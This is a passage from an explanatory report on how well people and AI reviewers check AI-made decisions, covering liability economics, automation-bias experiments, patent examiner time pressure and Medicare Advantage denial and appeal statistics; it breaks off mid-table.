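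If each wrongful approval cost the same agency $1,000, its best policy would be to read every approval for almost 4 minutes, even though only about 1.2% of them are wrong. That would take about 113 reviewers, who would catch about 48 errors a day. The agency would employ nobody to read the denials, one in three of which is wrong.

The $12 also leaves out anything the operator gains from a denial that stands. An insurer that keeps more than $12 on average from each wrongful denial makes money on its mistakes, and a longer check would reduce its income. Cheaper or faster review wouldn't help in that case, because the insurer has no financial reason to find the errors.

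### Who takes care when someone is liable

Liability can make the operator count the other $400. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the law professor Steven Shavell's economic theory of accident law, under which the loss should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. An AI workflow has at least two such parties, since the supplier can improve the system and the operator can check its output.

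De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper, compare several ways of dividing liability between an AI's developer and its operator. The operator chooses between a safe action and a risky one that benefits it but may harm someone else. One of their examples is a doctor choosing surgery. An insurer's refusal is similar because it saves the insurer money but harms the patient if it is mistaken. The operator can buy advice from an AI and pay to check whether the information behind it is sound. If it isn't, the advice is no better than a coin toss. The operator also suffers a loss if someone is harmed, which covers damage to its reputation and its concern for that person.

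In one of their numerical examples, the risky action gains the operator 4 and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20. If the harm occurs, the operator itself loses 4. A check costs 0.2 and detects unsound information 80% of the time. If the operator is liable, it checks favourable advice when the chance that the AI's information is sound is between about 14% and 89%. Above 89%, it acts on the advice unchecked, which is efficient because the operator bears all the losses if the advice is wrong. If the supplier is liable instead, the operator never checks and acts on every favourable recommendation.

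If only the operator is liable, the supplier stops improving the AI. Buyers can't see how much the supplier has spent on accuracy, so they won't pay more for it, and the supplier doesn't have to pay damages.

| Who pays for the harm | Does the operator check? | Does the supplier improve the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, when a check is worth its total cost | No, unless buyers can observe accuracy |
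| Supplier | Often too little, and never in the illustration | Yes, if it expects the operator to use the AI |
| Supplier if the operator checked, otherwise operator | Too much | Only if it expects checks |
| Nobody | Only as far as its own loss requires | No |

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability gives the better overall result only when it leads to checks that are worth making. If the AI is so accurate that nobody needs to check it, supplier liability is better because it keeps the supplier improving the AI. The best rule may therefore change as AI gets better. The supplier and operator can also share liability. As the operator's share grows, the operator makes better choices about checking and acting, but the supplier invests less.

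Concern for reputation has to be strong to replace liability on its own. With the same numbers and nobody liable, the operator's own loss would have to rise from 4 to more than 14, about 70% of the harm the operator causes, before it checked at any level of AI accuracy. Greater concern for reputation can also backfire when the supplier is liable. A cautious operator may refuse to use the AI unless it is very accurate, and a supplier that doesn't expect to reach that level may give up trying.

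Under the rule that moves liability to the supplier if the operator has checked, operators may check only to escape liability. De Chiara and colleagues show this for low-risk actions, which the operator would have taken without any check. The operator stays liable if a check finds a fault, so it benefits more from a check that rarely finds one. This gives operators a financial reason to rubber-stamp decisions.

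Their model also assumes that the liable party pays for all the harm, which requires someone to discover the harm. If the agency owed $400 for each wrongful denial but only 12% came to light, it would pay an average of $48 per wrongful denial. Adding the $12 it already loses on each, it would check for about 7 minutes and let through 135 errors a day. It would bear the full loss only if it were charged about $3,300 for each error discovered.

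Suppliers and operators can also divide losses by contract. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers sued by copyright owners over its AI's output, and suggest that such a promise may also commit the company to avoiding infringement. The people an operator turns down have no such contract. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) nevertheless predicts that, until high-risk duties under the AI Act take effect in December 2027, contracts will determine whether human review in the EU is real, if anything does.

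### When the reviewer takes the blame

An operator can also reduce its exposure by letting the reviewer take the blame for an error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, apply the idea to people who supervise AI agents. They argue that a supervisor needs adequate knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Without these, a pause button or an approval step mostly determines who gets blamed. Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where people checked scientific work rather than decisions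 about other people.

Blaming reviewers wouldn't fix the agency's review, because a fine can't give them more time. With 80 seconds per file, each of the six reviewers passes about 60 wrongful denials a day. Charging a reviewer $412 for each would come to almost $25,000 a day, against a daily wage of $300. A reviewer who feared the fine would sensibly either resign or reverse every doubtful denial, and reversing them would let through many of the 900 people who really are ineligible.

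Blaming the reviewer can also weaken the operator's own reason to take care. If dismissing the reviewer satisfies the public, the operator's reputation suffers less, which leads to less checking in De Chiara and colleagues' model. Blame can also leave the cause of the error in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the person who approves the last step is exposed, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations open their records of failures to independent review.

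### What holds operators back

Operators also have reason to avoid wrongful denials because customers may leave. If each departing customer costs the operator $300 in lost profit, one departure for every 50 wrongful denials adds $6 to the $12 and reaches the operator's $18 threshold. One departure for every ten would make 5-minute checks worthwhile, and those checks would catch more than half of the errors. But people can't take their benefit claims to another agency, and many American employees have the insurer their employer picked. Some departures also help the operator, as when an insurer loses a patient whose treatment is expensive.

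Reputation gives operators a reason to prevent errors only if people find out about them. A wrongful denial looks much like a correct one to the person who receives it, and nobody outside the agency can tell that one in three is a mistake. Public attention tends to come after many cases have accumulated, so it is likely to do more to discourage dramatic errors than a steady number of ordinary ones.

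Reviewers' sense of duty may be the strongest restraint on skipping review while the AI makes many mistakes, but it weakens as mistakes become rare. Suppose a reviewer is willing to spend $50 worth of effort to spare someone a wrongful denial, attention again costs 10 cents per minute, and the operator sets no time limit. The reviewer would read each file for about 20 minutes if one denial in three were wrong, 6 minutes if one in 30 were, and not at all if one in 300 were. Knowledge at Wharton likewise says that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. The calculation assumes that reviewers weigh their effort against the harm they could prevent, so it doesn't fit a reviewer who reads every file because that is the job.

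Appeals make the operator pay for some of its mistakes, but the operator can influence how many people appeal. At the agency, checking saves money once more than 18% of wrongly denied people appeal. The agency can save more by discouraging appeals than by checking. If a confusing letter cut the appeal rate from 12% to 6%, the agency would save $2,700 a day without correcting any errors. A free and simple appeal process raises the appeal rate, which makes the operator pay for more of its mistakes and gives people back some of what they lost.

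Competition can push operators to cut review or to improve accuracy. Most applicants are eligible and correctly approved, so they notice how fast the answer comes and never learn how the operator treats the people it refuses. An operator that competes for them has a reason to cut anything that looks like delay. But a rival could compete on accuracy if customers could compare error rates. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, suppliers invest in accuracy when buyers can observe it, even if only the operator is liable. Operators can also review denials without slowing the majority, since approvals can still go out unchecked. Only the people the agency was about to refuse would wait longer for a careful check, and a third of them would get their money as a result.

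## Experiments on people and AI systems checking AI output

The models of review assume that reviewers find more errors when they look for longer, that pay can persuade them to look, and that too much trust in an AI makes them stop early. Researchers have tested these assumptions, mostly by giving people AI output with planted mistakes.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online work platform and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, labeled on screen as the AI's answer. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

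Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly. Someone who marked every figure incorrect without looking would have scored 57%.

Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants only to mark wrong figures, and the other half to also find and type the right ones. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but threw out fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.028), but it disappeared after adjusting for personal characteristics and time spent.

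An operator that tracked only accuracy would see no harm in such a rule. But if the example agency's reviewers could uphold a denial with one click and had to write a justification to reverse it, and they behaved like these participants, they would reverse fewer denials, whether the denials were correct or wrongful. Fewer ineligible people would get money by mistake, and more eligible people would go without. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct what the first rejects. An operator could also require a written reason for either decision, which would slow down every check.

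Some errors were much harder to catch than others. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions printed on the screen. On one table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A denial that misapplies an eligibility rule would probably be one of the harder errors to catch.

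The experiment is only weak evidence that longer checks catch more errors. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (r below 0.04). After adjustment for other factors, slower participants were more accurate and caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have differed from the faster ones in other ways.

Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who liked AI less caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The paper shows these differences in a chart but doesn't give their size. Participants who had skipped the survey performed much like those who liked AI more. An operator that asks enthusiastic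 staff to review its AI may therefore be choosing people who are more likely to miss its mistakes.

First impressions mattered less than the researchers expected. Half of the participants saw three correct figures at the start and half saw three wrong ones, and the two groups did about equally well on the remaining seven.

### Paying people to look harder

Beck and colleagues also offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the number of errors people accepted.

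In the theory of reviewer pay, a bonus for right decisions gets more expensive as AI errors become rarer. In this experiment, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so a bonus should have had a good chance of working. But the bonus averaged only 7.5p per person for about nine minutes of work, or less than a penny per table, whereas the example agency had to offer about $9.50 per file to keep a reviewer checking through the tenth minute. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best.

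Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The advice was wrong for half of the 24 reviews. In the basic condition, workers earned $0.50 for each right answer. In another, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. When they could lose money, workers took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

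People working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, which is close to guessing. The penalty made people spend longer, but they found little in the extra time that could tell them whether the AI was wrong. In terms of the search model, the average time needed to find an error was so long that a little more effort achieved almost nothing. Pay can't make up for evidence missing from the file or for a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for.

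### Time limits

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

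| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Experts with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

AI help significantly reduced the average error. The countdown seemed to increase the error, but across the whole experiment the effect could easily have been chance (p = 0.19). Experts relied on the AI more with a countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 (p < 0.01).

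The researchers also counted how often the AI's advice led experts to abandon a correct answer. One type of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that line. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, an expert who was right without the AI switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. In 29, the AI's advice led an expert to correct a mistake. The AI improved the average estimate, but at the 25% line more of these changes were for the worse.

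Of the 38 cases, 19 occurred under the countdown and 19 without it. Those under the countdown were further from the truth, by 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but 19 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 may reflect the normal variation when people estimate the same image twice. Rosbach and colleagues add that a countdown on each image is a poor imitation of a real deadline, which usually comes from a pile of specimens waiting for review.

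Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, analysed the same 28 experts again and found that they gave the AI more weight when it agreed with their mistaken first estimate. Their confidence averaged 3.87 out of 5 when the AI agreed with that estimate and 3.24 when it disagreed. The countdown weakened this tendency, apparently because hurried experts relied more on the AI whatever it advised.

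Online workers reacted more clearly to a time limit. In a third condition of Haduong and Smith's experiment, a right answer earned the $0.50 only if it came within 30 seconds. People took about 20 seconds, compared with 30 without a limit, so they hurried more than they needed to. They kept fewer of their own correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and accuracy fell slightly. One wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." If the agency's reviewers reacted the same way to an 80-second target, they would spend less than 80 seconds on each file.

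### Wrong suggestions in medical images

The best-known measurement of automation bias in medicine is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical reasoning.

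| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and by about 37 even among very experienced ones. The study used no real AI, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez therefore treats the study as proof that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but doesn't use its figures to estimate how often this happens in practice.

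Experience protected readers more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

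An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's radiology trade report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers spent less time looking at the cancers the AI had missed. Unnecessary prompts also used up review time, as readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

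Training may not remove the problem. In another trial in the review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a chatbot's help. Those whose chatbot advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

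People may defer to each other as much as they defer to AI. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. Reviewers might therefore be about as biased if a junior colleague drafted each decision instead of an AI.

### When people aren't swayed by the machine

Admissions officers at a highly selective American university behaved differently in a 2022 field experiment on 19,545 applications, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, and the officers saw a computer-generated score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score predicted, from past decisions, how likely the applicant was to get in.

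The researchers built two such models, one from a single year of past applications and one from two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 14,305 of the applicants. A random draw decided which model's score the officers saw, so chance determined whether they saw the more or the less favourable score for each of these applicants.

The higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Officers did not respond more when the two scores were further apart. The higher score went with more admissions at some gap sizes and fewer at others. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in every demographic group the researchers examined. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the most to lose from a bad draw, the higher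 score went with slightly fewer admissions.

The experiment rules out an effect larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed got in, so a one-point increase would still improve such an applicant's chances by a quarter. The measured increase of 0.42 points would improve them by about a tenth.

Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers ignored the score or took it seriously while allowing for its imprecision. Either way, the officers had a different task from the agency's reviewers, who accepted or rejected a machine's decision. The officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. There is also no agreed right answer about who deserves a place, so the experiment can't show whether officers catch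 errors. It does show that experienced people with other evidence and discretion can see a machine's number without letting it decide the outcome.

Other research in Lee and colleagues' survey of the field is mixed. Staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In a randomised trial, showing judges a risk assessment of people awaiting trial had little effect on their decisions. But in another experiment, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

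The strongest evidence in favour of faster review comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez summarises, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. To measure the errors that got through, researchers also counted cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, so the faster procedure was no worse. The trial did not measure deaths.

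Sánchez suggests that such tasks go well because the AI marks a particular spot that the reviewer can check quickly. A conclusion in fluent prose takes almost as much work to check as to reach independently. If so, AI will help a reviewer find a missing payslip more than it will help one judge whether an illness prevents someone from working. No trial has compared the two kinds of task directly.

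### When people make good output worse

A reviewer who changes a correct output also creates an error. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a professional task that took about 26 minutes on average. Participants worked without AI or with one of 13 models of different strengths. Experts graded the results from 0 to 7, and participants earned double their $15 fee for a grade of 5 or more.

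On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Merali also graded what the models produced by themselves. Those grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models scored above 6. But people who used the models scored about 4.35 whichever one they had.

| | AI alone | Person with that AI |
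|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | about 5 to 6 | about 4.3 |

Merali concludes that people improved weak drafts and worsened strong ones, pulling both towards their own standard. If reviewers do the same, review removes the whole gain in quality from a better AI. But the experiment had no separate review step. Participants chatted with the model and put together their own reports, so some may never have seen its best answer.

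Sánchez reports a similar gap in a trial of 50 physicians who worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

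These results make the harm from wrongful reversals as important to an operator as the number of errors caught. If the agency's AI became better than its reviewers at judging eligibility, reviewers who trusted their own judgement could do more harm than good. The agency could check for this by having independent auditors judge samples of the denials that reviewers reversed and those they upheld.

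### AI reviewers with the wrong error rate

Operators can also use a second AI to check the first. Lijo tested AI reviewers on drafts of short briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. Some reviewers received the true error rate in their instructions, while others received a false rate of 3%.

The misinformed reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, while those given the true rate always looked something up. Twelve of the 40 drafts contained an error, and the misinformed reviewers let nine of the 12 through, so 22.5% of their briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. None of the other reviewers' briefs did. The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to an average of 135 minutes in later losses per draft, based on the 600 minutes that Lijo had assigned to each wrong figure. It would have saved time overall only if each wrong figure had led to a loss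 of less than about 95 minutes.

Across the three versions of the test, all 20 reviews that consulted a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it. The 16 errors that got through did so because the reviewers never consulted such a line. An operator can therefore learn a good deal from logs of which documents an AI reviewer opened, even before knowing which decisions were wrong.

These results support the search model's prediction about overconfidence, but they don't show how people would behave. An AI reviewer acts on the error rate in its instructions, while people form their own views of a machine. Beck and colleagues' participants trusted the machine about as much when they had just seen three wrong figures as when they had just seen three correct ones. People also get tired and bored. On the hardest emissions tables, many people gave the wrong answer even with the relevant rules on the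 screen, whereas Lijo's AI reviewers never gave a wrong answer once they had found the right line.

### Errors too rare for an experiment

Reviewers can miss an AI error or raise a false alarm about a correct output, and the balance between these mistakes changes when AI errors become rare. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts said how much they agreed with the AI's grades, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of those errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct grades. The table applies these rates to the agency's 1,350 denials a day.

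| AI error rate on denials | Wrongful denials | Caught | Correct denials flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 450 | 198 | 90 |
| 1 in 30 | 45 | 20 | 131 |
| 1 in 300 | 4.5 | 2 | 135 |

When one denial in three is wrong, about two-thirds of the reviewers' flags are correct, but when one in 300 is wrong, only about one flag in 70 is correct. At that lower error rate, reviewers who reversed every denial they flagged would approve 135 ineligible people a day along with two eligible ones.

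Reviewers who learned that their flags were nearly always wrong would probably raise fewer of them and then miss more of the real errors. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in visual search, called the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss things more often when those things are rare. Lijo cites this research but points out that his own test can't measure the effect, because it included no faulty drafts at an error rate of 2% and one at 5%.

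The search model also predicts that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, even if the reviewers are fully alert. When the agency's reviewers check for the best length of time, they catch about 96% of errors if one denial in three is wrong, but only about 56% if one in 30 is, because long checks are less worthwhile when errors are rare. Boredom would lower the catch rate further.

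Experiments have little to say about such conditions because their error rates are so high.

| Experiment | AI output that was wrong | Work per person |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 scored figures | 10 tables, about nine minutes |
| Haduong and Smith | 12 of 24 pieces of advice | about 30 minutes |
| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | 12 of 40 suggestions | 50 mammograms |
| Physicians trained in AI, in Sánchez | errors in 3 of 6 cases | 6 cases |

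One in three denials by the example agency's present AI is wrong, which falls within this range, but a good system's error rate would be far below it. Researchers plant errors because natural ones are too scarce to study. For example, an AI model that drafted 140 briefs for Lijo made no mistakes of its own. If one file in 300 had a natural error, an experiment would need 30,000 files to show reviewers 100 errors, and checking them at 10 minutes each would take 5,000 hours.

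Medical researchers have the same problem when they test how well people detect disease. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half of the cases were cancers, whereas radiologists doing standard reading in the MASAI trial found cancer in one woman in 200. Reviewers who know that a test contains many errors will probably search harder than they would in ordinary work, so the detection rates from such tests may be too optimistic. But many planted errors also give reviewers more chances to be misled. The share of people who follow wrong advice in a test is therefore a poor guide to the number of wrong decisions an operator will make.

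These experiments could understate or overstate how carefully people check AI output at work. Participants might be less careful than professionals because an online worker who accepts a wrong emissions figure hurts nobody and may lose only a small bonus, while a radiologist who misses a cancer has to think about the patient and possibly a lawsuit. But employees also have managers who count completed files, and none of these experiments gave people a quota to meet week after week. The longest sessions lasted about as long as a claims reviewer works before the first break of the day, so fatigue and habit had little time to build up.

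A longer Polish study that Sánchez reviews followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres who began using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared the colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost some of the habit of looking for themselves, but the study wasn't randomized, and a change in the mix of patients could also explain part of the fall.

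## Official records of denials, appeals and reviewer workload

Examiners at the US Patent Office work under a quota for years, unlike participants in the experiments on checking AI output. Researchers can use the office's records to follow the same examiner's decisions as the time for each case shrinks.

### Patent examiners with half the time

An examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, mainly by searching earlier patents and publications for anything that already covers it. The patent office sets the hours per application by technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and enforces them through a quota of work credits that it checks every two weeks. Each promotion cuts the hours by 10 to 15%. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, an examiner gets 19.7 hours at grade GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex, the hours fall from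 45.1 to 23.4.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to measure the effect of time pressure. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, using more than a million applications decided by about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012. No AI recommended decisions to the examiners, so automation bias can't explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within small groups of examiners, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better inventions. Above the lowest grades, the applications' observable features, such as whether the applicant was a large company, hardly changed from grade to grade.

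Examiners granted a larger share of applications after every promotion. The average grant rate was 68%. Compared with the same examiner's rate at GS-7, the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher at GS-9 and 18.6 points higher at GS-14. Controlling for years of experience reduces the GS-14 difference to 10.3 points. The rate jumped on promotion and then drifted down while the examiner stayed at the same grade, which suggests that examiners slowly learned to work within the new limit.

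They also searched less. On average, the examiner rather than the applicant had found 55% of a patent's cited references. That share fell by about 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14, or 2 points after allowing for experience. Rejections for obviousness became a smaller share of all rejections. These take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious next step.

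To check the quality of the additional patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. About 44% won approval from both foreign offices. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents from GS-14 examiners than for those from GS-7 examiners.

That 7-point drop is an average over all the patents a senior examiner grants, most of which a junior examiner would also have granted. The study's estimates imply grant rates of roughly 54% at GS-7 and 72% at GS-14, so about a quarter of the patents a GS-14 examiner grants would have been refused at GS-7. If these extra patents account for the whole drop, and foreign applicants' cases follow the same pattern, the extra patents were about 27 points less likely than the rest to pass both foreign offices.

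Promotion changes other things besides time. Examiners can sign some decisions alone once they reach the upper part of GS-13, and all decisions at GS-14, so some of the increase could come from lighter supervision. But 14.8 of the 18.6 points came before either change. Supervisors might have informally relaxed their review at the earlier promotions, but they would then have had to tighten it again over the following years to produce the downward drift. Higher pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners' grant rates don't jump when they get raises within a grade.

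The errors went in one direction because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is supposed to grant it. In the example agency, the default is the AI's recommended denial, so the same shortage of time would leave wrongful denials in place.

### Who pays for a weak patent

The person who receives a wrongly granted patent has no reason to complain. The patent harms people who took no part in the decision, namely competitors who pay for a licence or abandon a product, later inventors whose work it blocks, and customers who pay a monopoly price.

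Shorter examinations also have value because they shorten the Patent Office's queue, and long waits delay useful inventions. Frakes and Wasserman don't claim to know whether the office has struck the right balance, but they point out that the backlog is much easier to see than the quality of examination. In its 2008 annual report, the office called reducing the wait its biggest challenge.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner. By their rough calculation, the savings on lawsuits would exceed the additional payroll. The calculation leaves out the licence fees that businesses pay to avoid lawsuits, and including them would strengthen the case for more hours. The law professor Mark Lemley had argued in 2001 that longer examinations might not be worth the money, because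 few patents matter enough to reach a court, and a court can cancel a bad one.

### Denials of nursing-facility care

American health insurers have a financial incentive to refuse treatment, and refusal is also the default. More than half of Medicare beneficiaries now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. The insurers keep what they don't spend on care. Nearly all members need prior authorization for at least some treatments, usually expensive ones.

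*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 on short stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. For every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. Patients or their providers appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21 of the appeals. Nobody contested the other 98 denials.

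Denial rates at individual insurers ranged from 0.4% to 23%. The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processed half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. The denial rate was 40% for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% for everyone else.

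The trade publication Healthcare Dive attributes the high average largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals and overturned the denial in 99.7% of them. Whether a UnitedHealth denial stood therefore depended almost entirely on whether anyone appealed. The other 18 insurers must also have had a high overturn rate, about 92% together, for the average to reach 95%.

Patients who win an appeal can still be charged for the days they spent waiting for the decision. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, reports from the same findings that people who appealed waited around six days for a decision, and that 17% waited ten days or more. Many wait in a hospital bed. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care at Substantially Higher Rates* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that many plans charge members for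 each day in hospital.

### Two sets of figures for all treatments

The inspector general's report covers one kind of care in one month. For the whole programme, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. The example agency's assumed appeal rate of 12% is close to the 11.5% reported here, but it applied only to people who had been wrongly denied, whose real appeal rate is unknown.

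KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) gives figures for 2025 that look like a sharp change for the worse.

| Medicare Advantage | 2024 figures | 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 80.7% | 67% |
| Where the numbers come from | Counts that insurers send to Medicare | Percentages that insurers post on their websites |
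| Insurers | The whole programme | The six largest, with 69% of members |
| Requests | All | Standard only, leaving out urgent ones |
| How KFF averaged them | By number of requests | By number of members |

Much of the gap comes from how KFF calculated the average. A new federal rule made insurers post their own percentages for 2025, but not the number of requests behind them, so KFF had to weight each insurer by its membership. This weighting gives more influence to insurers that receive few requests and deny many of them. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If two insurers of equal size had those rates, their average denial rate would be 6.4% weighted by requests and 8.5% weighted by membership.

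Some of the rise may be real. UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests in 2025 and Elevance denied 5%, both higher than their 2024 rates. But the 2025 figures leave out urgent requests, which insurers deny slightly less often, so these comparisons are rough. Because insurers didn't have to publish how many denials people appealed, nobody can calculate from the 2025 figures what share of all denials the insurers reversed.

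### What an overturn rate proves

In 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, which is 9.3% of all denials, or about 380,000. They upheld another 2.2% after an appeal. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%, so the overturn rate doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong.

If appeals always reached the right answer, between 9.3% and 97.8% of denials were wrongful. The true share within that range depends on how much more likely people are to appeal a wrongful denial than a correct one. Each row of this table fits the 2024 figures exactly.

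| Share of all denials that were wrongful | Wrongly denied people who appealed | Correctly denied people who appealed |
|---|---|---|
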